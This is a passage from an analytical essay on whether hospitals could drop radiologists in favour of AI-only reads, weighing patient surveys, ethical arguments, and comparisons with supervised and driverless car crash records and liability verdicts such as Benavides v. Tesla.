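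*Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* reports a 2024 survey of 1,534 patients at a clinic for people with breast symptoms. Of these patients, 61 per cent agreed to a radiologist and an AI tool both reading their mammogram, and 67 per cent disagreed with AI as the sole reader. Even if AI proved more accurate, 66 per cent would still prefer a radiologist to review the images.

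That last figure is consistent with patients wanting a radiologist for the sake of accuracy, because the comparison was not clearly between a better AI and a worse radiologist. A patient could think that the AI is more accurate than a radiologist and that both together are more accurate still. She may be wrong about how much the radiologist's check adds, but she would not be giving up accuracy for human contact. To separate the two motives, researchers would have to tell patients that adding the radiologist makes the result worse, and then ask again.

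Attitudes differ between countries. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use*, a study of women in the screening programme in Victoria, Australia, summarises earlier surveys. Swedish women strongly supported both autonomous and assistive AI, though they trusted a doctor working with AI most. British, Dutch and Italian women were less willing to let AI work alone. *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* reports that most of the women studied wanted radiologists to read mammograms without any help from AI.

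The Serbian study also summarises a British survey of women of screening age. They most supported AI as an aid or as a replacement for one of two readers, and least supported AI that sorts scans before anyone reads them. They were neutral on replacing all human readers. Katz's plan depends on this kind of sorting, so it may be among the hardest arrangements for patients to accept.

### How the question changes the answer

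Surveys of the general public show broadly the same pattern, with one large exception. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. It found that 6 per cent were open to AI analysing medical scans by itself, 60 per cent were open to it if a human made the final review, and 26 per cent were not open to it at all. The last group comes closest to wanting a radiologist to work without AI.

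In November the polling company Gallup and the non-profit West Health published a survey of 5,330 American adults. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports that 13 per cent were comfortable with AI reviewing their images without a doctor involved. The share was 53 per cent if a doctor could override the AI's decision, and 52 per cent if a doctor made the decision with some help from AI.

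The exception is a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells information and software to clinicians. According to the company's *AI in clinical settings is creating both alignment and tension*, 59 per cent of patients were comfortable with AI interpreting X-rays "completely on its own".

| Survey | AI alone | AI with a human check |
|---|---|---|
| Ozcan and colleagues, US women at screening | 4% accept | 71% prefer AI as a second reader |
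| Pasquini, US adults | 6% open | 60% open |
| Thompson, US adults | 13% comfortable | 53% comfortable |
| *Patient perceptions and attitudes*, breast clinic patients | 67% disagree | 61% agree |
| Wolters Kluwer, patients | 59% comfortable | no comparable figure |

The gap between 13 and 59 per cent is too large to be due to chance. People asked about an X-ray may think of a broken wrist, while people asked about medical images may think of cancer. People may also accept AI alone more readily when a survey does not compare it with an arrangement that keeps the doctor. The vendor's figure deserves less weight because four other groups answered so differently and the company benefits from enthusiasm for AI.

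Wording matters even within a single survey. Pew found that 60 per cent of respondents were open to AI analysing scans with a final human review, but Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) shows that 60 per cent would feel uncomfortable "if their doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments". At least a fifth of the sample must have given both answers. The scan question specified that a human would have the final say, while the other question also covered treatment and didn't specify the doctor's role.

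The same appendix shows that 65 per cent of women were uncomfortable, compared with 54 per cent of men. Wolters Kluwer found a wider gap on X-rays, with 71 per cent of men and 47 per cent of women comfortable with AI alone. This is awkward for hospitals because the evidence for AI is strongest in breast screening, where nearly all patients are women.

It is also unclear which way opinion is moving. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) describes patients in the Gallup survey as growing more comfortable. But SSRS's *Among those who use AI, half of Americans rely on AI* reports that the share of Americans open to AI as part of their care fell from 52 per cent in 2024 to 42 per cent in January 2026.

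### Whether doctors underestimate their patients

Gallup also surveyed 1,007 healthcare providers. While 56 per cent of patients said they would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions that their doctor could override, only 36 per cent of providers thought most of their patients would be.

The two percentages measure different things, because 56 per cent is a share of patients, while 36 per cent is the share of providers who guessed that a majority of their own patients would be comfortable. If every provider had guessed 49 per cent, none would have expected a majority, yet the guesses would have been only 7 points too low. Some providers may also treat patients who are warier than average. Providers do seem to lean towards pessimism, but the survey can't show by how much.

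Doctors' misjudgment concerns AI under a doctor's control. According to Gallup's figures, a hospital executive would be right to assume that patients would dislike AI-only reads. Correcting doctors' beliefs might therefore speed up the use of assistive AI without removing the radiologist's sign-off.

### What patients do

What people tell a pollster costs them nothing. Paying, waiting or going elsewhere gives better evidence of how firmly they hold a preference.

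RadNet, an American chain of imaging centres, has charged women about $40 to add AI to a mammogram. At a radiology conference in 2024, researchers from its AI subsidiary reported that 36 per cent of roughly 750,000 women had paid for it. A radiologist still read every scan, so the women were buying an extra check, much like those in Texas who wanted AI as a second reader. To find out whether patients would choose AI-only reads, a clinic would have to make them the standard and charge for adding a radiologist.

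The students in Longoni's first experiment also made a real choice, although little was at stake. Cadario and colleagues tested their explanations outside the laboratory, in Google advertisements for an app that checks for skin cancer, and found that explaining the algorithm helped there as well. Clicking an advertisement is a weak commitment, but the result suggests that information can change behaviour as well as survey answers.

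Faster results may persuade patients more than explanations do. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2025 study, asked 802 Australians of screening age to choose repeatedly between two screening services that differed in the role of AI, its accuracy, the wait for results and other features. On average, they disliked services in which AI read alone or sorted the scans. They would accept AI in place of one of two human readers if results came 10 days sooner, and AI that sorted the scans if results came 21 days sooner. These choices were hypothetical, but they give hospitals a measure of patients' reluctance in days, and a service that already sends results within a week cannot send them 21 days sooner.

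Outside imaging, many Americans already use AI instead of seeing a doctor. Gallup estimates that about 14 million adults have skipped a visit to a provider after using it for health information. They could ask a chatbot immediately, for little or no money, and still see a doctor later. But if software wrongly clears a woman's mammogram, she has no reason to think she needs a second opinion.

Opt-outs are easier to misread. In a poll described in TechTarget's *Consumers turn to AI to fill in healthcare experience gaps*, 83 per cent of Americans said patients should have the right to opt out of AI in their care, but many of them may want that choice without ever using it. Opt-out figures from a programme like MASAI would not show how many women would refuse a read by AI alone, because women there would have been declining AI alongside a radiologist. A clinic would learn much more by offering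 AI-only reads and recording how many women ask for a radiologist.

### How the preference could reach a hospital

Patients rarely choose their radiologist, and most never meet her. Their wishes can influence a hospital only if they know who or what reads the scan and can act on it.

According to Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 46 per cent of Americans are unsure whether a provider has ever used AI in their care. The report also found that 81 per cent want to be told if AI analyses their scans, and 63 per cent of all respondents want more say over whether providers use AI at all. If a hospital drops its radiologists and tells patients, it gives each of them a reason to ask for one. Saying nothing risks a worse reaction later, since patients increasingly read their own reports and can see that no physician signed them.

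Patients who learn that no radiologist checks the AI's reads can complain, which takes up staff time even when the hospital does nothing in response. They can also go elsewhere, which is easy for an American woman with several imaging centres nearby if one of them advertises a radiologist. A patient with a suspected stroke goes where the ambulance takes him. The pressure from patients leaving should therefore be strongest in screening, which healthy people book in advance.

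The biggest risk for screening programmes is that people stop attending. The researchers predicted from the Australians' choices that a badly chosen way of using AI could reduce participation by up to 22 per cent. The actual fall might be smaller, because predictions from hypothetical choices tend to be too high and a real programme could explain its plans and change them. But even a small fall would matter to the people who run a public programme, because it depends on attendance.

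Voters can also act through legislatures. KFF reports that 30 states passed 115 measures on AI in 2026, and that human oversight of AI in healthcare was among the most common subjects. At least five states restricted AI in mental health care, generally by requiring a licensed human to provide therapy. These laws are consistent with public polling, but professional associations also wanted oversight, and the timing alone doesn't establish whose views influenced legislators.

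Sellers of medical AI have a commercial reason to keep physicians involved. Bonezzi suggested that having doctors "verify and endorse" an AI's recommendations would be key to winning consumers' trust, according to NYU Stern, the business school where he worked. A radiologist's signature provides that endorsement whether or not she catches any errors.

There is less reason to think that patients' wishes now stop a hospital like Katz's from using AI alone, because the rules on mammograms and hospital reports would require a physician even if every patient were happy without one. Patients' wishes would matter more if those rules were gone, because hospitals would have to decide for themselves, and the first to drop its radiologists would stand out.

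### Whether to honour the preference if AI alone is better

If software alone ever proves more accurate than software with a radiologist, a hospital that keeps the radiologist to please patients will miss cancers it could have found. Whether it should still keep the radiologist is a moral question that depends partly on why patients want one.

A defender of the preference for a human doctor can appeal to autonomy. Competent adults may refuse treatment that would help them, and doctors respect the refusal even when they think it foolish. In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence*, Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm (2020) extend this right to diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. They argue that patients need physicians to help them form and act on their own values, that AI systems can be biased and opaque, and that people may reasonably worry about what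 AI will do to healthcare as a whole.

The argument about patients' values is strong for treatment, where one patient will accept harsh side effects for a few more months of life and another won't. It is weaker for a screening mammogram, because whether a shadow looks like cancer doesn't depend on what the woman values. Bias is a better reason for caution in screening, at least until the software has proved accurate for women like her.

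Refusing a service is also different from demanding another. A woman may decline an AI read, but someone then has to provide a radiologist. If radiologists are scarce, a sicker patient waits while one reads her scan. Public health systems already limit what patients can ask for. In Britain, for example, a patient who is still worried after two radiologists have read her scan has no right to a third.

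According to the accountability argument, patients are owed money when care goes wrong, but they also want an explanation from someone who understands the decision and could have made it differently. Software can't give a sincere apology. On this view, the radiologist would still be valuable even if her check caught nothing, because she has taken responsibility for the patient.

A radiologist's signature provides accountability only if she has judged the scan herself. If she approves hundreds of AI results without looking closely, she can be blamed for an error but can't explain the decision, because she didn't make it. The hospital could instead appoint a physician to answer for the software as a whole, with the authority to test it, change its threshold and switch it off. That physician would control the things that most affect the software's errors, and could meet a patient harmed by an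 error. Some patients would still feel that nobody had taken responsibility for them in particular.

The harm the hospital could have avoided counts against both arguments. In a hypothetical programme that screens 100,000 women, 600 of whom have cancer, radiologists would find 540 of the cancers and AI alone would find 560, with no more false alarms. For any one woman, insisting on a radiologist adds a 1 in 5,000 chance of a missed cancer, and an adult is surely entitled to take that risk for herself. But across the programme, the same choice means 20 more missed cancers, and some of those women would have been content with the AI and would be harmed by a preference they don't share.

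AI alone finds 560 cancers only if all 100,000 women still come for screening. If attendance fell by 4 per cent, and the women who stopped coming had average risk, it would find about 538, fewer than the radiologists did. Someone who cares only about preventing harm would then have to take the preference for a human doctor seriously, even if it rested on a mistake. A programme could first try to correct the mistake by publishing error rates and explaining plainly how the software works, then monitor attendance as it introduced AI-only reading.

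The programme could also let women choose, which would respect those who want a radiologist without making everyone else pay for it. This would work well if few asked for one, but if two thirds did, as the breast clinic survey suggests they might, the programme would have to keep most of its radiologists. Charging for a radiologist, as RadNet charges for AI, would reduce requests, but poorer women would get the AI-only read even if they didn't want it.

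## Crash records of supervised and driverless cars

Some drivers, like radiologists, have to supervise software that is said to outperform them. Tesla sells a system that steers, brakes and changes lanes. The company's published figures show far fewer crashes per mile with the system than human drivers have, but Tesla still requires the driver to watch the road.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2 (supervised), the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches for hazards and remains responsible. At Level 4 (driverless), the car drives itself within set conditions, such as the streets of one city, and nobody has to be ready to take over. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dossier written to win European approval, points out that the levels describe how the maker divides responsibility, not how capable the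 car is. The distinction between assistive and autonomous radiology software is also based on how the maker divides responsibility.

The crash record of a supervised system measures the car and the driver together. It leaves out crashes the driver prevented by grabbing the wheel in time. If the driver fails to notice the car's mistake, the resulting crash counts against both of them. Only a driverless system's record shows how the car performs without a person watching.

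### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla reported on its safety page one major collision per 5.3 million miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its Level 2 system, according to Electrek. The rate it gave for the average American driver was about eight times as high, at one per 660,000 miles. In Europe, from 10 April to 26 July 2026, Tesla reported no collisions in 26 million motorway miles with the system and 88 in 267 million with manual driving (EVwire, 2026). At the manual rate, the system would have had eight or nine collisions, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

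The American average is a poor benchmark for Tesla's cars because it includes milder crashes than Tesla's own count does. Tesla counts a collision in its own cars as major if it sets off an airbag or a similar one-use restraint. For the national figure, it counted every vehicle in a crash where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Cars often need towing when no airbag has gone off, and a car with only a dented bumper counts if the other car was towed. Crashes not reported to the police lower the national figure, but drivers probably report most crashes serious enough to need a tow truck.

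The average car on American roads is also more than 12 years old, and many cars of that age lack automatic emergency braking. Phil Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* raises this among other objections and calls Tesla's report "marketing puffery". By Tesla's own figures, reported in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026), Teslas driven by hand with modern safety features went about 2.2 million miles between major collisions, more than three times as far as the average American vehicle. Using these Teslas as the benchmark reduces the factor of eight to about 2.4.

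Road type also affects the comparison, because motorways have the fewest major collisions per mile and drivers use the supervised system disproportionately there. In North America in 2025, motorways made up 63 per cent of the system's miles but only 46 per cent of the miles that people drove by hand in Teslas with modern safety features. The table uses collision data from Tesla's European dossier, and its ratios are calculated from the dossier's counts. The data cover January to October 2025, and the Dutch vehicle authority helped to audit them.

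| Supervised driving | Compared with | Major collisions per million miles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | Older Teslas without modern safety features, all roads | 0.12 v 1.18 | 10.0 |
| Motorways | Newer Teslas driven by hand, all roads | 0.12 v 0.51 | 4.3 |
| All roads | Newer Teslas driven by hand, all roads | 0.20 v 0.51 | 2.5 |
| All roads | Newer Teslas driven by hand, adjusted to the same mix of roads | 0.20 v 0.39 | 2.0 |
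| Motorways | Newer Teslas driven by hand, motorways | 0.12 v 0.21 | 1.8 |

An advertiser could truthfully say that the system has a tenth of the major collisions, and a critic could use the same data to say that it has a little over half. The adjusted ratio of 2.0 is the fairest summary of the five. The difference is still large, and if the system caused all of it, the system would be preventing half of the major collisions.

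Tesla's data can't show that the system reduced crashes. Tesla says it could not control for traffic, weather, time of day or route difficulty, and that its results are observational associations, not causal estimates. Drivers choose when to use the system. If they switch it off in heavy rain or before a confusing junction, the hardest miles and any crashes on them count as manual driving.

Tesla attributes a collision to the system if it was active at any point in the previous five seconds. This includes crashes where the driver took over at the last moment, but not those where the driver took over ten seconds earlier because the situation was becoming dangerous. Tesla reports that drivers have been switching the system off less often while its collision rate has fallen on roads other than motorways. Better software would explain both trends, although some drivers may also have come to trust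 the system more.

Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, come closer to testing the software alone, although Tesla employees rode along as monitors for much of the period. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles. Human drivers would have had about four by Tesla's benchmark for minor collisions, or 1.6 by a federal estimate, so the robotaxis crashed roughly four or eight times as often. This comparison is probably unfair to Tesla, because federal rules make operators of automated cars report very slight contacts that no human driver would report. The count is also small enough for chance to affect the result, and the true ratio by Tesla's benchmark could be anything from about two to nearly seven.

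### What insurers' researchers found

American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI). Insurers pay for crashes, so they have a reason to want to know which technologies prevent them. The two organisations studied older Level 2 systems from Nissan and BMW, which keep a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead.

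According to CleanTechnica (2024), HLDI found 13 per cent fewer insurance claims for damage to other people's property among BMW and Mini cars with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. Cars that also had adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic, had 25 per cent fewer. Adding lane-centring, which makes the system Level 2, brought no further significant reduction in either make.

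Claims data don't record whether the system was on or what kind of road the crash happened on, so a benefit on motorways could be hidden by thousands of minor collisions in car parks. Jessica Cicchino, who leads research at IIHS, therefore used police reports in *Convenience or safety system?* (2024). She counted only rear-end and lane-departure crashes on limited-access roads, where a Level 2 system should help most. BMWs with the system did no better than BMWs with only lane-departure prevention, but Nissans with it had a lower crash rate, as Automotive Dive reports.

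The study also compared crash rates on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where drivers would seldom use these systems. Fewer crashes there would suggest that the cars differed in some other way, such as in who bought them. IIHS found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

These findings show that a supervised system can do much of the driving without measurably improving safety, and that emergency braking, which needs no supervision, can account for much of a newer car's safety benefit. They don't refute Tesla's figures, because the cars studied dated from 2013 to 2019 and their systems could not stop for a red light or turn at a junction.

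### Waymo's record without a driver

Waymo runs a taxi service with nobody in the driver's seat. Remote staff can advise a car in a confusing scene, but they don't supervise every trip. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from reports the company must file with the federal government. They based the human benchmark on police-reported crashes and mileage for the same kinds of vehicle and road in the same places.

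Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes with any injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where injury crashes fell by 96 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists also fell significantly, and none of the 11 crash types showed a significant increase.

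Waymo has since extended the analysis on its website to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. It reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark and 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The second figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be between about 85 and 99 per cent.

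Waymo's human benchmark needs as much scrutiny as Tesla's. Police never hear about many injury crashes, so Waymo assumes 32 per cent are missing and raises the human rate to match. Without that adjustment, its 82 per cent reduction would be about 74 per cent. Waymo also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which is sensible but makes the benchmark vary greatly between cities. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.56. Waymo's reduction is larger in San Francisco almost entirely because the human benchmark is higher there.

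An independent 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found that driverless Waymo cars were involved in 68 per cent fewer crashes that people should report to police (cited in Jang, 2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*). That count includes minor crashes, so it isn't surprising that the reduction is smaller than Waymo's figure for injuries. In an earlier study by Waymo's team, covering 7.1 million miles, injury crashes fell by 80 per cent and police-reported crashes by 55 per cent.

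Insurance claims support the same conclusion. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of 25.3 million miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent models, it had 86 and 90 per cent fewer. The age of the comparison cars therefore made little difference to Waymo's result, whereas it accounts for much of Tesla's apparent advantage.

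### Crashes from behind, empty cars and deaths

Rear-end collisions are Waymo's weakest category, with 88 injury crashes where 169 were expected. They make up nearly half of its injury crashes, but the driverless car is usually the one hit. Jang examined driverless crashes from several companies, mostly Waymo's, and found that in the more serious rear-end collisions the driverless car struck another vehicle about once for every eight times it was struck. Driverless cars may be hit partly because they brake abruptly and surprise the drivers behind them. Jang found no sign of this, but the study is a preprint that used a language model to classify many of the crashes.

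Empty cars also complicate the comparison. About half of the driverless crashes Jang examined happened with no passengers aboard, for instance on the way to a pickup, so there were fewer people to injure. Among the more serious crashes, 28 per cent of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of the human-driven ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the figure rose to 44 per cent, which closed about two fifths of the gap.

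Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anyone involved, including people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not a passenger is aboard. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed fell by 82 per cent, as did injury crashes. This is good evidence against the claim that empty cars explain most of the reduction, though they may still explain some of the fall in injuries.

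Waymo's figures exclude motorways, where its mileage is still limited, and don't adjust for time of day. Its cities also get hardly any snow. The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the results don't show that the software is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo has compared its software with a model of such a driver in simulations, but no crash rate is available for real ones because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

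Deaths are still too rare for a reliable comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would average around three deaths over Waymo's whole distance. Even a record of no deaths would barely be distinguishable from theirs. Waymo says it lacks the mileage for a statistically significant result, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries instead of reporting them separately.

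### Whether drivers keep watching

A supervised system, unlike a driverless one, depends on a person who is still paying attention when it makes a mistake. Staying attentive is hard when serious mistakes are rare. At Tesla's 2025 collision rate, someone who drove 12,000 miles a year with the system on would have a major collision about once in 400 years. She would have to take over more often than that, but she would learn from most trips that watching makes no difference. Radiologists checking accurate software are in a similar position.

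Investigators have found that some drivers had stopped watching the road before a crash. In March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's simpler Level 2 system, steered into a motorway barrier in Mountain View, California. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major American accidents, found that the driver neither braked nor steered away and was probably distracted by a game on his phone. The same month, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its operator was paid to supervise the car, but the Board found that she had been looking at her phone until about a second before the impact.

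The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined a much larger set of Autopilot crashes. In April 2024 it reported 467 in which misuse of the system or a lapse by the driver had apparently played a part. At least 13 were fatal. In many of the frontal collisions, an attentive driver would have had time to react. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen their warnings to drivers to pay attention. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked, because cars with the new software had also crashed.

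NHTSA next investigated Full Self-Driving. In October 2024 it began examining crashes in glare, fog and dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened an inquiry into reports that cars ran red lights and broke other traffic laws with the system engaged. Opening an investigation does not establish a defect, and NHTSA learns of crashes far more reliably than of miles driven without incident. But these cases are evidence against assuming that a driver will correct every software error.

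Driver monitoring is supposed to keep drivers attentive. Early versions mostly checked for pressure on the steering wheel, which a driver can supply while reading a message. Newer ones also use a camera to track the driver's eyes and head. In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems and found 11 poor and only one acceptable. Its researchers also observed that drivers who used Autopilot for a month learned to satisfy the reminders while still doing other things.

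Tesla presents its own monitoring data as evidence that drivers stay alert. Of 513 million lane changes made under the supervised system over two months in late 2025, 2.5 per cent (about 13 million) came within seven seconds of a warning to the driver. The figure includes only lapses that the monitor detected, and a driver can look straight ahead while thinking about something else.

In a second test, Tesla found that drivers using the system checked a mirror, window or screen before changing lanes at least as often as those driving by hand. On changes to the right, 92 per cent did so with the system and 81 per cent without it. But the drivers were from Tesla's engineering fleet in Europe and knew the system far better than most customers do. Tesla says demonstration drives with untrained people gave consistent results.

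In the same dossier, Tesla asked European regulators for an exemption that would let the car start manoeuvres such as lane changes regardless of what the monitor had detected about the driver's state.

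## Who is blamed when a supervised car crashes, and how radiology compares

When a supervised car crashes, the software has often made a mistake that the driver failed to correct, so prosecutors and juries have to decide whom to hold responsible. They would face the same question if a radiologist signed off on a scan in which she and the software had both missed a tumour. Hardly any such radiology cases have reached a verdict, but a few car cases have.

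### The Tempe prosecution

Rafaela Vasquez was supervising the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a dark street, away from any crossing. Uber's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not recognize that she was moving into the car's path, according to Fox News. Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking while its software was driving and relied on the operator to brake, but it had not designed the system to warn Vasquez.

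A county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal charges, as Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) note in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. The National Transportation Safety Board later criticised Uber's safety procedures and oversight of operators. But it named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the main cause, according to Motor Authority.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber employees while a television show played.

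Vasquez only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. She had no say in how Uber set up the braking, and she alone faced charges. But her job was to watch the road, and she wasn't doing it. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, so no jury decided how much Uber was at fault.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A jury divided the fault in a case from Key Largo, Florida. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and began looking for it. The car ran a stop sign at more than 60 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, was standing beside it with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was severely injured.

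In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, so most of what Tesla owes doesn't depend on its share of the fault.

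The plaintiffs argued that the name Autopilot misled drivers about what the system could do. They also said the car lacked three features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera-based check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists these features in order to dispute the plaintiffs' claims about them.

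The Chamber, which filed its brief with other business groups in support of Tesla, replies that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. It also says that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that such verdicts amount to an "innovation tax". The accelerator argument is a good answer to the claim about braking but a weaker one to the claim about unsuitable roads, because a driver who can't switch on Autopilot may hesitate to look for his phone.

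In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to The Independent's *Judge orders Tesla to pay $243 million over fatal Autopilot crash*. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory ones, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, that limit would be about $128 million.

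The plaintiffs responded in September that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla misled McGee (Curley 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

Benavides appears to be the only verdict against Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash. The company won two jury trials in 2023. One was over a Model S that swerved into a kerb in Los Angeles. InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that jurors told Reuters they blamed the driver's distraction because Tesla had warned drivers about the system. The other was over a fatal crash, and Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the driver had been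 drinking.

Since the Benavides verdict, Tesla has mostly avoided juries. It had settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits by February 2026, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. By July it had settled a lawsuit over a fatal 2023 crash involving Full Self-Driving, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026).

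In September, Tesla settled with the family of Genesis Mendoza Martinez, whose Model S hit a parked fire engine in California. *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the judge had called the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading". Lambert also writes that Tesla lost badly the one time it let a fatal case reach a jury, but this overlooks the company's 2023 win.

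Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, but most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. If McGee had sued, the same division of fault would have left him with nothing in most states, according to Marquette University Law School. A patient whose diagnosis was missed is in the same position as the bystanders, because he did nothing to cause the error.

His lawyers could adapt the plaintiffs' arguments against Tesla and argue that the software should have refused images from scanners nobody had tested it on, or detected when radiologists were signing reports without opening the scans. A radiology company would probably have a better defence than Tesla did, because it sells to trained professionals and can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning those professionals. That defence would not protect it from a claim that the design was defective.

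### How people blame a driver and a car that both fail

The Benavides jury assigned twice as much fault to the driver as to the company. Experiments by Awad and colleagues suggest that people tend to blame the human more when a human and a machine share control. Participants read about hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver meant to correct the first one's mistakes, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death.

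If only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. If both did, they blamed the human more. In the first experiment, with 786 Americans, the gap was about 17 points out of 100. It was 11 points when the stories looked like newspaper articles, and under 3 when the researchers repeated that version with a nationally representative sample of 2,000. The human got more blame each time, but a gap as small as the last one might make no difference to a verdict.

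Participants also blamed the machine less when it had a human supervisor. In the second experiment, they gave the car or its maker an average rating of 75.6 when a fully automated car caused the death, but 59.5 when a human was supposed to be supervising it. A radiologist who missed the same tumour as the software might protect a hospital in a similar way. Awad and colleagues conjecture that the pattern may extend to doctors, but they didn't test it.

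They also worried that juries would be too lenient with carmakers, and suggested that federal law should set safety standards instead. The Benavides jury was not lenient, awarding $200 million in punitive damages, but it heard weeks of evidence about Tesla's conduct, while the participants read only a short story.

AuntMinnie's *Self-driving doctors?*, an older opinion article that offers the car industry as a model for medical AI, claims that society tolerates machine errors less than human ones. It gives no data, but later research on cars offers some support. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) found in three studies with 4,566 people that consumers were reluctant to adopt automated cars unless the cars were extremely safe. One reason was that most people think they drive better than average. This shouldn't apply to radiology, since hardly any patients think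 they could read their own scans.

De Freitas and colleagues, in *Public perception and autonomous vehicle liability*, studied crashes that another driver had caused. Participants held the maker of an automated car more liable than a human driver in the same position, because they more readily imagined what the automated car could have done differently. Jurors might judge an AI-only read the same way, since they can easily imagine a radiologist looking at the scan.

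These results are compatible with the experiments by Awad and colleagues, because people can judge an automated system strictly when it acts alone and still shift some of the blame to a human supervisor when there is one. If they do both, a hospital that dropped its radiologists would be judged more strictly and would have no radiologist to share the blame.

### Releasing the driver

Under California law, drivers remain responsible for safe driving while a driver-assistance system is on, according to *Une Tesla en mode Full Self-Driving tue un piéton de 71 ans*, a French report from October 2026. It describes a Tesla that killed a 71-year-old man crossing a motorway at night. The driver told the police that Full Self-Driving was on, and the police have not said whether it contributed to the crash.

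A carmaker can accept responsibility for how its system drives. Mercedes said it would do so while its Drive Pilot system was on. Drive Pilot works at Level 3, which means that the car drives itself in set conditions and the driver may look away but must take over when the system signals. Mercedes began selling it in Germany in 2022, and later in California and Nevada.

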